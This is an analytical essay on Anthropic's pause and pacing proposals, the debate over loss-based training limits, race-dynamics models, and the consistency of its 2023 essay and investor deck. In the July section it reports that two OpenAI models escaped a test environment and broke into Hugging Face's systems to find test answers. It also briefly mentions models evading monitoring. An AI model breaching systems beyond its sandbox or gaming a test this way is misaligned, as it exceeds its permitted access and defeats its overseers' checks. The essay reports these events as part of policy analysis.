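Nonbinding goals can also be easier to postpone. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which lists targets it describes as ambitious but not binding, Anthropic moved the date for the first phase of its experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September 2026. Its reason was sensible, as it wanted the same people to make more urgent improvements to ordinary security. But a late safeguard could delay the next model under the 2023 rule, while the new policy lets Anthropic change the date and keep training.

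### A pause that others would have to join

On 4 June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published *When AI builds itself* for the Anthropic Institute, the company's research group on the effects of AI. They warned about recursive self-improvement and asked for a way to slow AI development if the process got out of control. A single company could pause more easily than a group, but they thought a pause by one company would achieve little. It would change who leads the field without giving society the broader deliberation it needs, according to Quartz's (2026) summary of their argument.

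The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause. Several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier, in several countries, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause and what ends it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* points out that none of these arrangements exist.

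Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes Anthropic as saying that if systems for verifying a pause existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On its own, Anthropic offered only to research how such systems might work and bring people together to discuss them.

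The Internet Governance Project (2026) doubted that any such agreement could hold. It argued that every company and government would have a strong incentive to cheat, that nobody could force a powerful state to comply, and that checking compliance would mean surveillance of computing around the world. These are good objections to a permanent worldwide ban, but they apply less to a pause of a few months by a handful of American companies, whose large data centres a single government could inspect.

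In the same month, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed laws for developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These developers would have to test for catastrophic risks, hire independent evaluators and report serious incidents. The framework also set out ways for a government agency to block unsafe models, but focused mainly on deployment rather than on how fast companies could train new models.

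### What the staff asked for in July

Fear of the models themselves soon brought the rivals closer together. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei, several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google DeepMind and Meta signed it. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, which means deliberately slowing it without stopping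 it.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, and the statement did not commit Anthropic to anything. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but wanted the option of one. Still, the statement weakened the excuse that a company cannot slow down because its rivals would never agree, since the rivals' chief scientists signed the same request.

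### Amodei's essay of September

Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He later wrote that aligning the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over computers across the internet.

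He now believed that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to work on alignment. His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so they could check its safety practices, watch how it trained models and report incidents. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

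Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They are useful because an agreement to slow down will last only if the parties can check on one another. But an evaluator can report that a company is going too fast without being able to slow it down, and the steps that would slow Anthropic down all depended on someone else.

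### A six-week delay and a fourteen-day wait

This changed in the sequel, which Amodei published on 30 November. He announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Lotz (2026) adds in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Amodei was willing to extend the delay.

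Anthropic would also try out a 14-day waiting period between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. This would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next, and give staff time to find faults in a model before it can influence its successor.

Amodei wanted the law to require much more. He proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers, which an agency could lengthen. Anthropic's own experiment is between a sixth and a quarter as long. He also wanted mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. Under his proposal, the government could block internal training runs as well as public releases, which clearly goes beyond the emphasis of the June framework.

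How much do the voluntary measures slow things down? Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group, put them into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median delays:

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
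| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

By the same model, the six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is short because researchers can keep improving their methods and training their existing models in the meantime, and pretraining then benefits from what they learned. A 14-day wait matters more over time than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new model and interrupts the loop.

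Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can hurt a company commercially and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how real the delay is. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a batch of models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose such a trick. A third noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be harder to explain as a natural break. The embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the company's compute use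 before and during the delay.

The postponement is still the best evidence that Anthropic will sometimes delay a model for safety. The company decided that its safeguards were too weak for the next model and put off training it, much as the 2023 policy would have required. The difference is that Anthropic chose the standard, timing and length of the delay for itself.

### What should a limit measure?

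If companies agreed to slow down together, they would need a common measure of their progress. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

In pretraining, a model predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are small pieces of text, often parts of words, and the model gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is

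−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *N* is the number of tokens in the test and *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. One that always gave it a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is the same measure in another form, *e* raised to the power of the loss. In the second case it is 2, which means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

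In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed test made from the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki expected new transformative capabilities once loss reached 0.68 to 0.70. In a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, he wanted developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

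Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the details.

His first objection was that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general scale of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thought that companies could cheat with almost no downside, by training a model to have a worse loss without making it less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the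 letter Z, which could surely be extremely capable but would predict ordinary text badly.

The remaining drawback is that companies barred from improving pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce a model with the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

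Kaplan therefore wants to track loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thinks these measures could work with Amodei's waiting period. Anthropic published its own loss curve alone, but any limits would come from developers acting together.

Anthropic also has a competitive reason to dislike a limit on loss. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70. If one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses per token are 0.70 and 0.54, and the second seems much closer to the limit. A rule that didn't adjust for this might therefore stop Anthropic first. Kaplan's objections could still be right even if this motivated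 them, and the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 support him. Larsen and colleagues, who don't sell models, also concluded that a limit on loss would help, but less than other proposals.

### When can a leader afford to stop?

Anthropic's case against slowing down alone is sometimes right. Suppose, for example, that a company with a four-month lead over its nearest rival finds a safety problem and stops making its models more capable until it has solved the problem. The rival takes no such precaution and keeps going at its usual speed.

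| Time needed for the safety task | Position when the task is done | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | The leader is still 2 months ahead | 2 months |
| 4 months | The two are level | 4 months |
| 8 months | The former leader is 4 months behind | 4 months |

If the task takes two months, the pause does not pass the lead to anyone. The leader finds a solution before the rival reaches the dangerous level, and if the leader publishes it, the rival can use it in time. If the task takes eight months, the rival reaches that level after four months and spends the next four going further without a solution. Anthropic described this situation in its 2026 policy. Even then, the pause has held back the most advanced AI in the world by four months.

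A leader could also slow down instead of stopping. If it moved at half its rival's speed, a four-month lead would last eight months, long enough to finish the longest task in the table. But its models would still gain as much capability as they used to in four months, so this works only if the danger is at least that far away. Whatever pace the leader chooses, it can delay the frontier by at most four months before the rival catches up.

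A developer with a four-month lead may be able to stop for more or less than four months before a rival catches up. If the rival gets 80% of its progress by borrowing from the leader, as in Gan's model, it will need about eight months to catch up once the leader stops. If it gets half its progress that way, it will need about five and a half months. But a rival whose own research suddenly doubles in speed could catch up in two months.

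In November 2026 Epoch AI rated the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI as roughly equal, which suggests that Anthropic had little or no lead to give up. When two companies are level, a pause by one does not slow the frontier unless the other also pauses, so Anthropic was right to say that it could do little alone at that point. Its claim that a developer who pauses would lose its ability to do safety research is weaker. A developer that falls four months behind can still study models almost as capable as the best. It would lose that ability only if the pause lasted much longer, if its customers and investors left, or if the leaders then pulled far ahead.

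If the leading American companies all agreed to slow down, they would only have to worry about developers outside the agreement. Amodei wrote that these companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Together they could therefore delay the frontier by at most about that long, whereas Anthropic could hardly delay it at all by slowing down alone.

### Do the critics have a better plan?

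In September, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but an American lead of 6 to 12 months gives at most one extra year unless China slows down too. He supports export controls on chips, which might widen the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that there are ways to hold China back and that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He and his colleagues want to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. They would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

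In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the sequel to his September essay, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits. He also wrote that he believes people can build it safely, and that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop".

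This last promise does not depend on rivals, but it reverses the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic had to stop unless its safeguards were ready, whereas now it would stop if it became convinced that nobody can build AI safely. Amodei gave no test for deciding that, and a company whose income depends on building AI will not easily reach that conclusion.

Amodei's stronger point is about who would be left in the race. In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter Roger Dearnaley imagined an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the decisive AI quickly, and 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of building it, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60% to about 67%. But competing also makes the others hurry. If that lowered both of Dearnaley's figures by ten points, the overall chance would be about 57% with Anthropic in the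 race, and the world would be better off at 60% without it. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate the disagreement, which is about whether Anthropic is so much safer than its rivals that it makes up for the speed it adds.

Amodei acknowledged in his essay that the race to the top works better for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He added in a footnote that the approach still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz responded that if Anthropic can set a good example from second place or a shared first place, racing for superintelligence to set that example is a bad trade-off, especially since he considers even Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

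Other critics doubt the company's sincerity. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, accused Anthropic of wearing "two faces", warning the public about self-improving AI while boasting of it to investors. The institute, which campaigns against dangerous technologies, also cited the 2023 pitch deck, in which Anthropic promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because TechCrunch's original story connected the phrase with Constitutional AI, an existing training method. The institute's points about the weakened safety policy and the share prospectus are stronger. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wanted Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and push for laws to make its competitors stop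 too.

The timing has also raised suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public days before the June paper appeared, and Fortune (2026) also mentioned the two events together. A warning that a company's products may soon improve themselves also advertises those products. An agreed pause would have suited Anthropic too, because a pause tends to keep companies in their current order, and Anthropic released Fable 5 and took first place on Epoch AI's index five days after the paper.

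But a company that spends half a year preparing to sell shares will publish almost everything close to some step in the process, so what Anthropic would sacrifice under each proposal is a better guide than its timing. In June Anthropic promised to pause if others did, which required no sacrifice unless they agreed. The six-week delay requires one whatever its rivals do, but Amodei announced it less than two weeks after the shares began trading, when it could no longer lower the price Anthropic got for them.

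Amodei and Lifland disagree about a pause, but both want an agreement with China, and neither would let China win a race to superintelligence if no agreement were possible. Lifland would stop first and then negotiate, whereas Amodei would keep building at a slower pace while governments talk. The two governments made a small start in September 2026, when the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

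## Are the two accounts of the lead consistent?

By the end of 2026 Anthropic was asking for laws that would slow down every frontier developer, itself included. Critics still hold its two statements from the spring of 2023 against each other. Reduced to their main claims, they are:

1. Safety research, and influence over how others build AI, require an organisation that itself builds models at or near the frontier.
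2. The companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 will be too far ahead for anyone to catch in later training cycles.

Anthropic published the claim about presence in an essay and made the forecast in slides for investors. Whether the two are consistent depends on what "consistent" means. Both might be true, they might rest on the same beliefs about AI progress, they might recommend the same conduct, and Anthropic might have told each audience what mattered to that audience.

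### Can both claims be true?

The two accounts are consistent. Both would be true if, from 2027, three companies built all the best models, nobody else could catch them, and safety researchers needed models of that quality. Either could also be true without the other. Safety research might need frontier models even if the lead changed every few months, and one company might stay ahead permanently even if small models were enough for safety research.

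The accusation of contradiction comes mostly from a third statement, a promise not to push the frontier, as Dustin Moskovitz remembered it. When Claude 3 came out in 2024, people arguing about it online compared that promise with the pitch deck. One wrote that if Amodei had told investors he hoped for an insurmountable lead while telling Moskovitz he would avoid any meaningful lead, one of those statements had to be a lie.

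Gwern Branwen, who remembered a similar assurance, saw no direct contradiction, because a company can be far ahead without releasing its best model. Branwen imagined a market led by two companies. If a newcomer spent $10 billion to match them, they would cut their prices or release an improvement they had been holding back, and the newcomer would go bankrupt. Other companies would foresee this and give up. Another commenter doubted that investors would put billions into a company that had promised never to sell anything much better than its main competitor's product. Branwen's scenario makes the statements compatible, but there is no evidence that Anthropic had it in mind.

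By 2026 the top of the market looked a little like this. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as the two companies defining the course of AI and says the contest between them is too close to call. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts annualised revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, and calls it a two-horse race. But both companies keep releasing better models every few months, which Branwen's pair would not do, and they seem far more worried about each other than about newcomers.

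### Do they rest on the same beliefs about progress?

The two accounts are largely consistent. In the essay, Anthropic noted that training the largest models still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, and inferred that spending could grow a lot. A company that believed this would naturally ask investors for a billion dollars to train one model. Anthropic also expected AI to speed up AI research, which is the best reason to think a lead might last.

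The essay sounds less certain than the deck. In the essay, Anthropic wrote that its whole picture of rapid progress might be "completely wrongheaded", though it thought the picture more likely right than wrong. It found even the near future of AI systems very difficult to predict, and said of its own research that "planning is indispensable, but plans are useless". The reported line in the deck names two years and includes no exceptions. This isn't a flat contradiction, because one can be confident about how much compute companies will buy and still be unsure how the resulting models will behave. But a forecast about which companies will be able to catch up in 2027 depends on both the compute and the models' behavior.

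The two accounts share an expectation about the growth of training compute that has since turned out wrong. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and often much less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The growth that Anthropic expected in 2023 would have led to more than six times that figure by 2026.

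The estimate of one or two billion dollars for a frontier run is therefore too high for most of these models. At the same chip speeds and prices, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $140 million. Experiments, staff and failed runs still cost a great deal, but the price of a single training run can't keep followers out, so any uncatchable lead would have to come from knowing how to do something that others don't.

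### Do they recommend the same conduct?

In April 2023, both accounts gave Anthropic a reason to raise money and train a much stronger model, because OpenAI had just released GPT-4 and Claude was behind it. The case for doing so changes once a company has caught up.

If someone could guarantee Anthropic a permanent place six months behind the leader, with enough money for its research, the essay's reasoning implies that the company should probably accept. It would get most of what safety research needs without making anyone hurry, but an investor who had bought shares because of the forecast would be appalled.

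Some people at Anthropic understood the aim as modest. In a March 2023 forum discussion of Anthropic's essay, a commenter relayed an employee's recent remark, roughly that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack so that its research would be relevant, "but not at the actual front of the pack", to avoid speeding up the race. Amodei had told the Future of Life Institute's podcast that Anthropic shouldn't try to build models "way bigger" than other organisations', and should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. The deck's plan for Claude-Next did not necessarily break this rule, since rivals would also have improved by the time it was ready, but a tenfold jump in capability seems at odds with trying to stay slightly behind.

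If the modest aim was ever a policy, it was no longer one by 2024. In the forum thread *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commenter reports asking Anthropic whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic reportedly said that it did not, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release.

The forecast also bears on what a company can do once it leads. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that if a slowdown "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically", everyone could end up less safe. That worry only makes sense if followers can catch up when the leader slows down. Such a lead might still be uncatchable while the leader keeps going at full speed, but then the leader can't use much of it for safety. A company that plans to race ahead first and be careful afterwards therefore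 needs a lead that lasts even when it slows down.

### The forecast as a deadline

The accounts fit together best if one reads the forecast as a deadline for the claim that careful companies should be at the frontier. If followers could always catch up, a careful company could wait until the dangers were clearer and then raise the money to join the leaders. But if the leading group closes in 2026, a company outside it at that point can't join later. It has to study models that fall further behind each year, its rivals have no reason to copy it, and governments consult the leading companies instead. Anyone who accepts both claims should therefore want at least one careful company to join the group before it closes, and should be willing to give up a lot to make that happen.

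Each member of a closed group would also matter more. Three companies can agree to limit the pace of development more easily than ten, and outsiders who can't catch up can't take advantage of the agreement. A lead that is hard to close also makes it easier to believe Amodei's September 2026 argument that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

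A company that only wants a seat doesn't need to be first, but it still has a reason to keep moving towards first place. Nobody can know in advance how far behind the leader a company can be and still be in the group. Suppose the cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 12 months behind. A company six months behind then has a 50% chance of being in the group, and one three months behind has a 75% chance. Each month a company gains adds about eight percentage points.

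But every developer that considers itself the careful one can reason this way. OpenAI's founders also saw themselves as the people who should build AI safely. If three companies each hurry to join the leaders before it is too late to catch up, that point comes sooner, and each has less time for safety research than if none of them had believed the forecast.

### Where the accounts part

To be present at the frontier, Anthropic only needs to stay close to the leading companies, but in the investor pitch's forecast, the advantage goes to whoever is ahead when the gap becomes permanent. Anthropic's influence by example would also fade once rivals could no longer follow. Market power would replace it, and the essay gave no argument for wanting that power.

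How much this matters depends on how likely leads are to become permanent. The table gives invented chances that powerful AI turns out well, depending on what one careful company does:

| Policy | Leads can be closed | Leads cannot be closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 60% | 50% |
| Keep close | 66% | 53% |
| Try to lead | 62% | 60% |

If leads can be closed, keeping close is the best policy, because the company can do its research and set an example, while trying to lead mostly speeds up its competitors. If leads cannot be closed, much more depends on who is in front, and a company that kept close becomes a permanent follower with good models but little influence. On these numbers, keeping close beats staying out in both cases, so the argument for being at the frontier holds whether or not the forecast is true. But trying to lead becomes the best policy once the chance that leads cannot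 be closed rises above 4/11, or about 36%. Someone as confident in the forecast as the deck's wording implies would put the chance well above that.

The conflict largely disappears if the uncatchable leaders are a group and a company that keeps close is safely inside it. Keeping close might then be worth 61% instead of 53% in the right-hand column, and in both columns it beats trying to lead. This reading also best fits the deck's reported wording. It makes the essay and the deck easier to reconcile than critics usually allow, though where the group ends remains uncertain.

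A sceptic might object that entering the race does more harm than the table reflects. If another strong competitor lowers the chance of a good outcome by eight percentage points in every case, keeping close falls to 58% and 45%, which is worse than staying out in both columns. Trying to lead falls to 54% and 52%, and beats staying out only if the chance that leads cannot be closed is above 75%. Someone with these numbers would accept Anthropic's case for building frontier AI only if they also accepted the forecast. This is awkward for Anthropic because it did not publish the forecast.

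### What each audience heard

The deck was not public, but the essay was, so someone thinking of buying shares in April 2023 could learn that Anthropic had delayed the first Claude and might delay later models for safety. This mattered to investors because the company could lose its place among the leaders through such delays. Unless the unpublished slides contradicted the essay, investors had a fairly complete picture.

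Readers of the essay learned that Anthropic feared races and might even prefer the transition to powerful AI to take centuries. They did not learn that it expected the leaders to be out of reach after 2026 and was raising money to be one of them. That would have interested anyone deciding whether to work there, give money or defend the company in public. One critic in the 2024 argument suspected that the vagueness was deliberate, since safety-minded engineers are more willing to join a company they believe isn't racing.

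An Anthropic employee replied that, before joining, they had never understood the company to be promising not to advance the state of the art. They had thought the strategy was more amorphous, and involved careful thought about releases and stronger models for safety research. The essay also supports that reading. As far as the public record shows, the deck contradicts nothing in the essay, but the essay left out a belief that many readers would have wanted to know about. Investors and the public could finally read the same document when Anthropic filed its prospectus in 2026.

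### Does predicting a permanent lead speed up the race?

Racing to be first makes more sense if second place is worth nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes how this affects safety. In its model, several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

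A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own precautions alone.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader has to worry only about the team in second place. Call the difference between their capabilities *Δ*. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team must cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, and that is what winning would then be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

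*s* = *Δ* / *e*

At that level the second team gains nothing by cutting corners to win, so that is the safest the leader can be. If *e* is 1, a leader ahead by 0.25 has a 75% chance of causing a disaster. A leader ahead by at least *e* can take every precaution.

The table shows the overall risk of disaster when the maximum capability is 1, so that a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest:

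| Number of teams | Enmity | No team knows any capabilities | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Believing in uncatchable leads acts much like enmity, because a team with that belief expects less if another team wins. In the model, raising enmity (*e*) from 0.5 to 1 increases the risk with two well-informed teams from 42% to 67%. A large lead makes the leader safer, but until some team has one, the belief that leads are permanent makes everyone less safe. Both effects matter, and nobody had a large lead in 2023.

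Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that the first AI is so powerful that the race ends when someone builds it. This is in effect an even stronger version of Anthropic's forecast, so their results can't be evidence that the forecast is true.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, allow for a race that never ends. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and Amanda Askell later became the lead author of Claude's constitution. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, that several companies are competing, and that no leader is yet entrenched. They mostly treat companies as interested only in profit, which they don't believe but consider a useful worst case. Each company can develop AI responsibly or cut corners, and being responsible pays if

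*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*

where *p* is the chance that the other company is responsible. The letters *a* and *b* are what a responsible company gets when the other is responsible and when it isn't, and *c* and *d* are what a company that cuts corners gets in the same two cases.

Suppose that *a* is 4, *b* is 0, *c* is 3 and *d* is 2. A company should then act responsibly if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will too. If it comes to believe that a careful company which falls behind will never catch up, *b* might drop to −3, and it would need to be more than five-sixths sure. Cooperation becomes harder even though the other company hasn't changed. Askell and colleagues also found that the problem is worse when the front-runners are close, and warned that needlessly adversarial talk about AI development could become self-fulfilling.

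In 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A company that wanted only a safe outcome and a place near the frontier could make that promise, but it would be much harder to make to investors who had paid for a lead.

Anthropic did not announce its forecast, which became public when the deck leaked. Similar claims were already circulating by then, and VentureBeat wrote about "industrial capture", in which a few companies control most of the field's resources. Rivals probably learned little from the deck about what was at stake. The deck affected the race mainly by helping Anthropic raise money, a small amount compared with what Microsoft and Google were spending.

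The papers support different conclusions about whether OpenAI and Anthropic were wise to publish data on their internal models. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know one another's capabilities take more risks than teams that know nothing. Askell and colleagues expect openness to build the trust that cooperation needs, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy can hinder agreements. So the disclosures are likely to help if an agreement follows. If none does, OpenAI has mainly learned how fast it must develop its models to compete.

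### How close is this to a "pivotal act"?

Some writers on AI safety have considered a more drastic use of a lead, called a pivotal act, in which a careful group builds very powerful AI before anyone else and uses it in one decisive step to stop others from building dangerous AI. The argument for this starts as Anthropic's does, with the claim that powerful AI is coming and some of the people building it are careless, so it matters that a careful group gets there in time. A careful group that also became uncatchable might have the means to carry out such an act.

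The published lines of the deck claim much less than this. A company could have the best models for good and still be unable to prevent anyone from training a dangerous one, because a follower years behind can eventually reach the same level of danger. A pivotal act requires something closer to what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, or at least what Askell and colleagues describe as a lead large enough to undermine competitors.

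Anthropic's public plan for the worst case is to sound the alarm, which also relies on persuasion. In its later essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that democratically elected governments should be responsible for setting the rules. It has never publicly proposed to stop other developers by force, sabotage or any single act of its own.

*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, a forum post by an outsider, gives a more accurate summary. It says Anthropic wants to stay at the frontier to have "a seat at the table" when governments make policy, and to race to roughly human-level AI that can help with alignment research. The second aim, like a pivotal act, uses a lead to achieve safety, but the AI would work on alignment rather than interfere with other developers.

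The resemblance is strongest in foreign policy. Anthropic considers a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI one of the greatest threats to a good outcome, and it supports export controls that would deny China the chips it needs to catch up. These controls are an attempt to stop a rival from building something dangerous, but they work slowly, a government carries them out, and voters can reverse them.

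### Was it only a sales pitch?

One of Anthropic's defenders in the 2024 argument thought the forecast was just the usual exaggeration of a start-up raising money, and suggested that bold private pitches might be good for safety if they drew money away from less careful companies. A critic replied that if Anthropic really planned to avoid getting ahead, telling investors it would soon be too far ahead to catch went far beyond ordinary overselling and might even amount to fraud.

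The line is weak evidence of what Anthropic believed, because a company would want it in a pitch deck whether or not it believed the forecast. If a company that believed the forecast would include the line 80% of the time, and one that didn't would include it 40% of the time, someone who began with even odds should put the chance that Anthropic believed it at two-thirds. The essay is better evidence, because Anthropic had described the feedback loop from AI to AI research a month earlier to readers who weren't being asked for money. Amodei's cautious compute purchases in 2025 and 2026 are evidence against the belief, since a believer should have bought recklessly.

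The deck probably presented a lasting lead as more certain than its writers believed, though they did think it was a real possibility. The forecast would then be a milder version of the belief behind the essay, stated without the doubts. This would also help explain Anthropic's conduct, because a company that sees a one-in-four chance of being locked out will hurry without risking everything.

Few people have published anything on whether the essay and the deck are consistent, and most of the direct argument took place in those forum comments. Others have written about related questions. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* divides the company's founding theory into the need to stay at the frontier and the race to the top. Dubach finds that the first is "doing fine", while the second conflicts with what the company has become. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads a January 2026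 essay by Amodei as affirming a commitment to racing, and thinks anyone following the company should already have taken this into account.

If the forecast was a sales pitch, Anthropic did not necessarily hold two conflicting beliefs. But this reading raises a question about its honesty, because investors would have paid for a prediction that the company did not fully believe.
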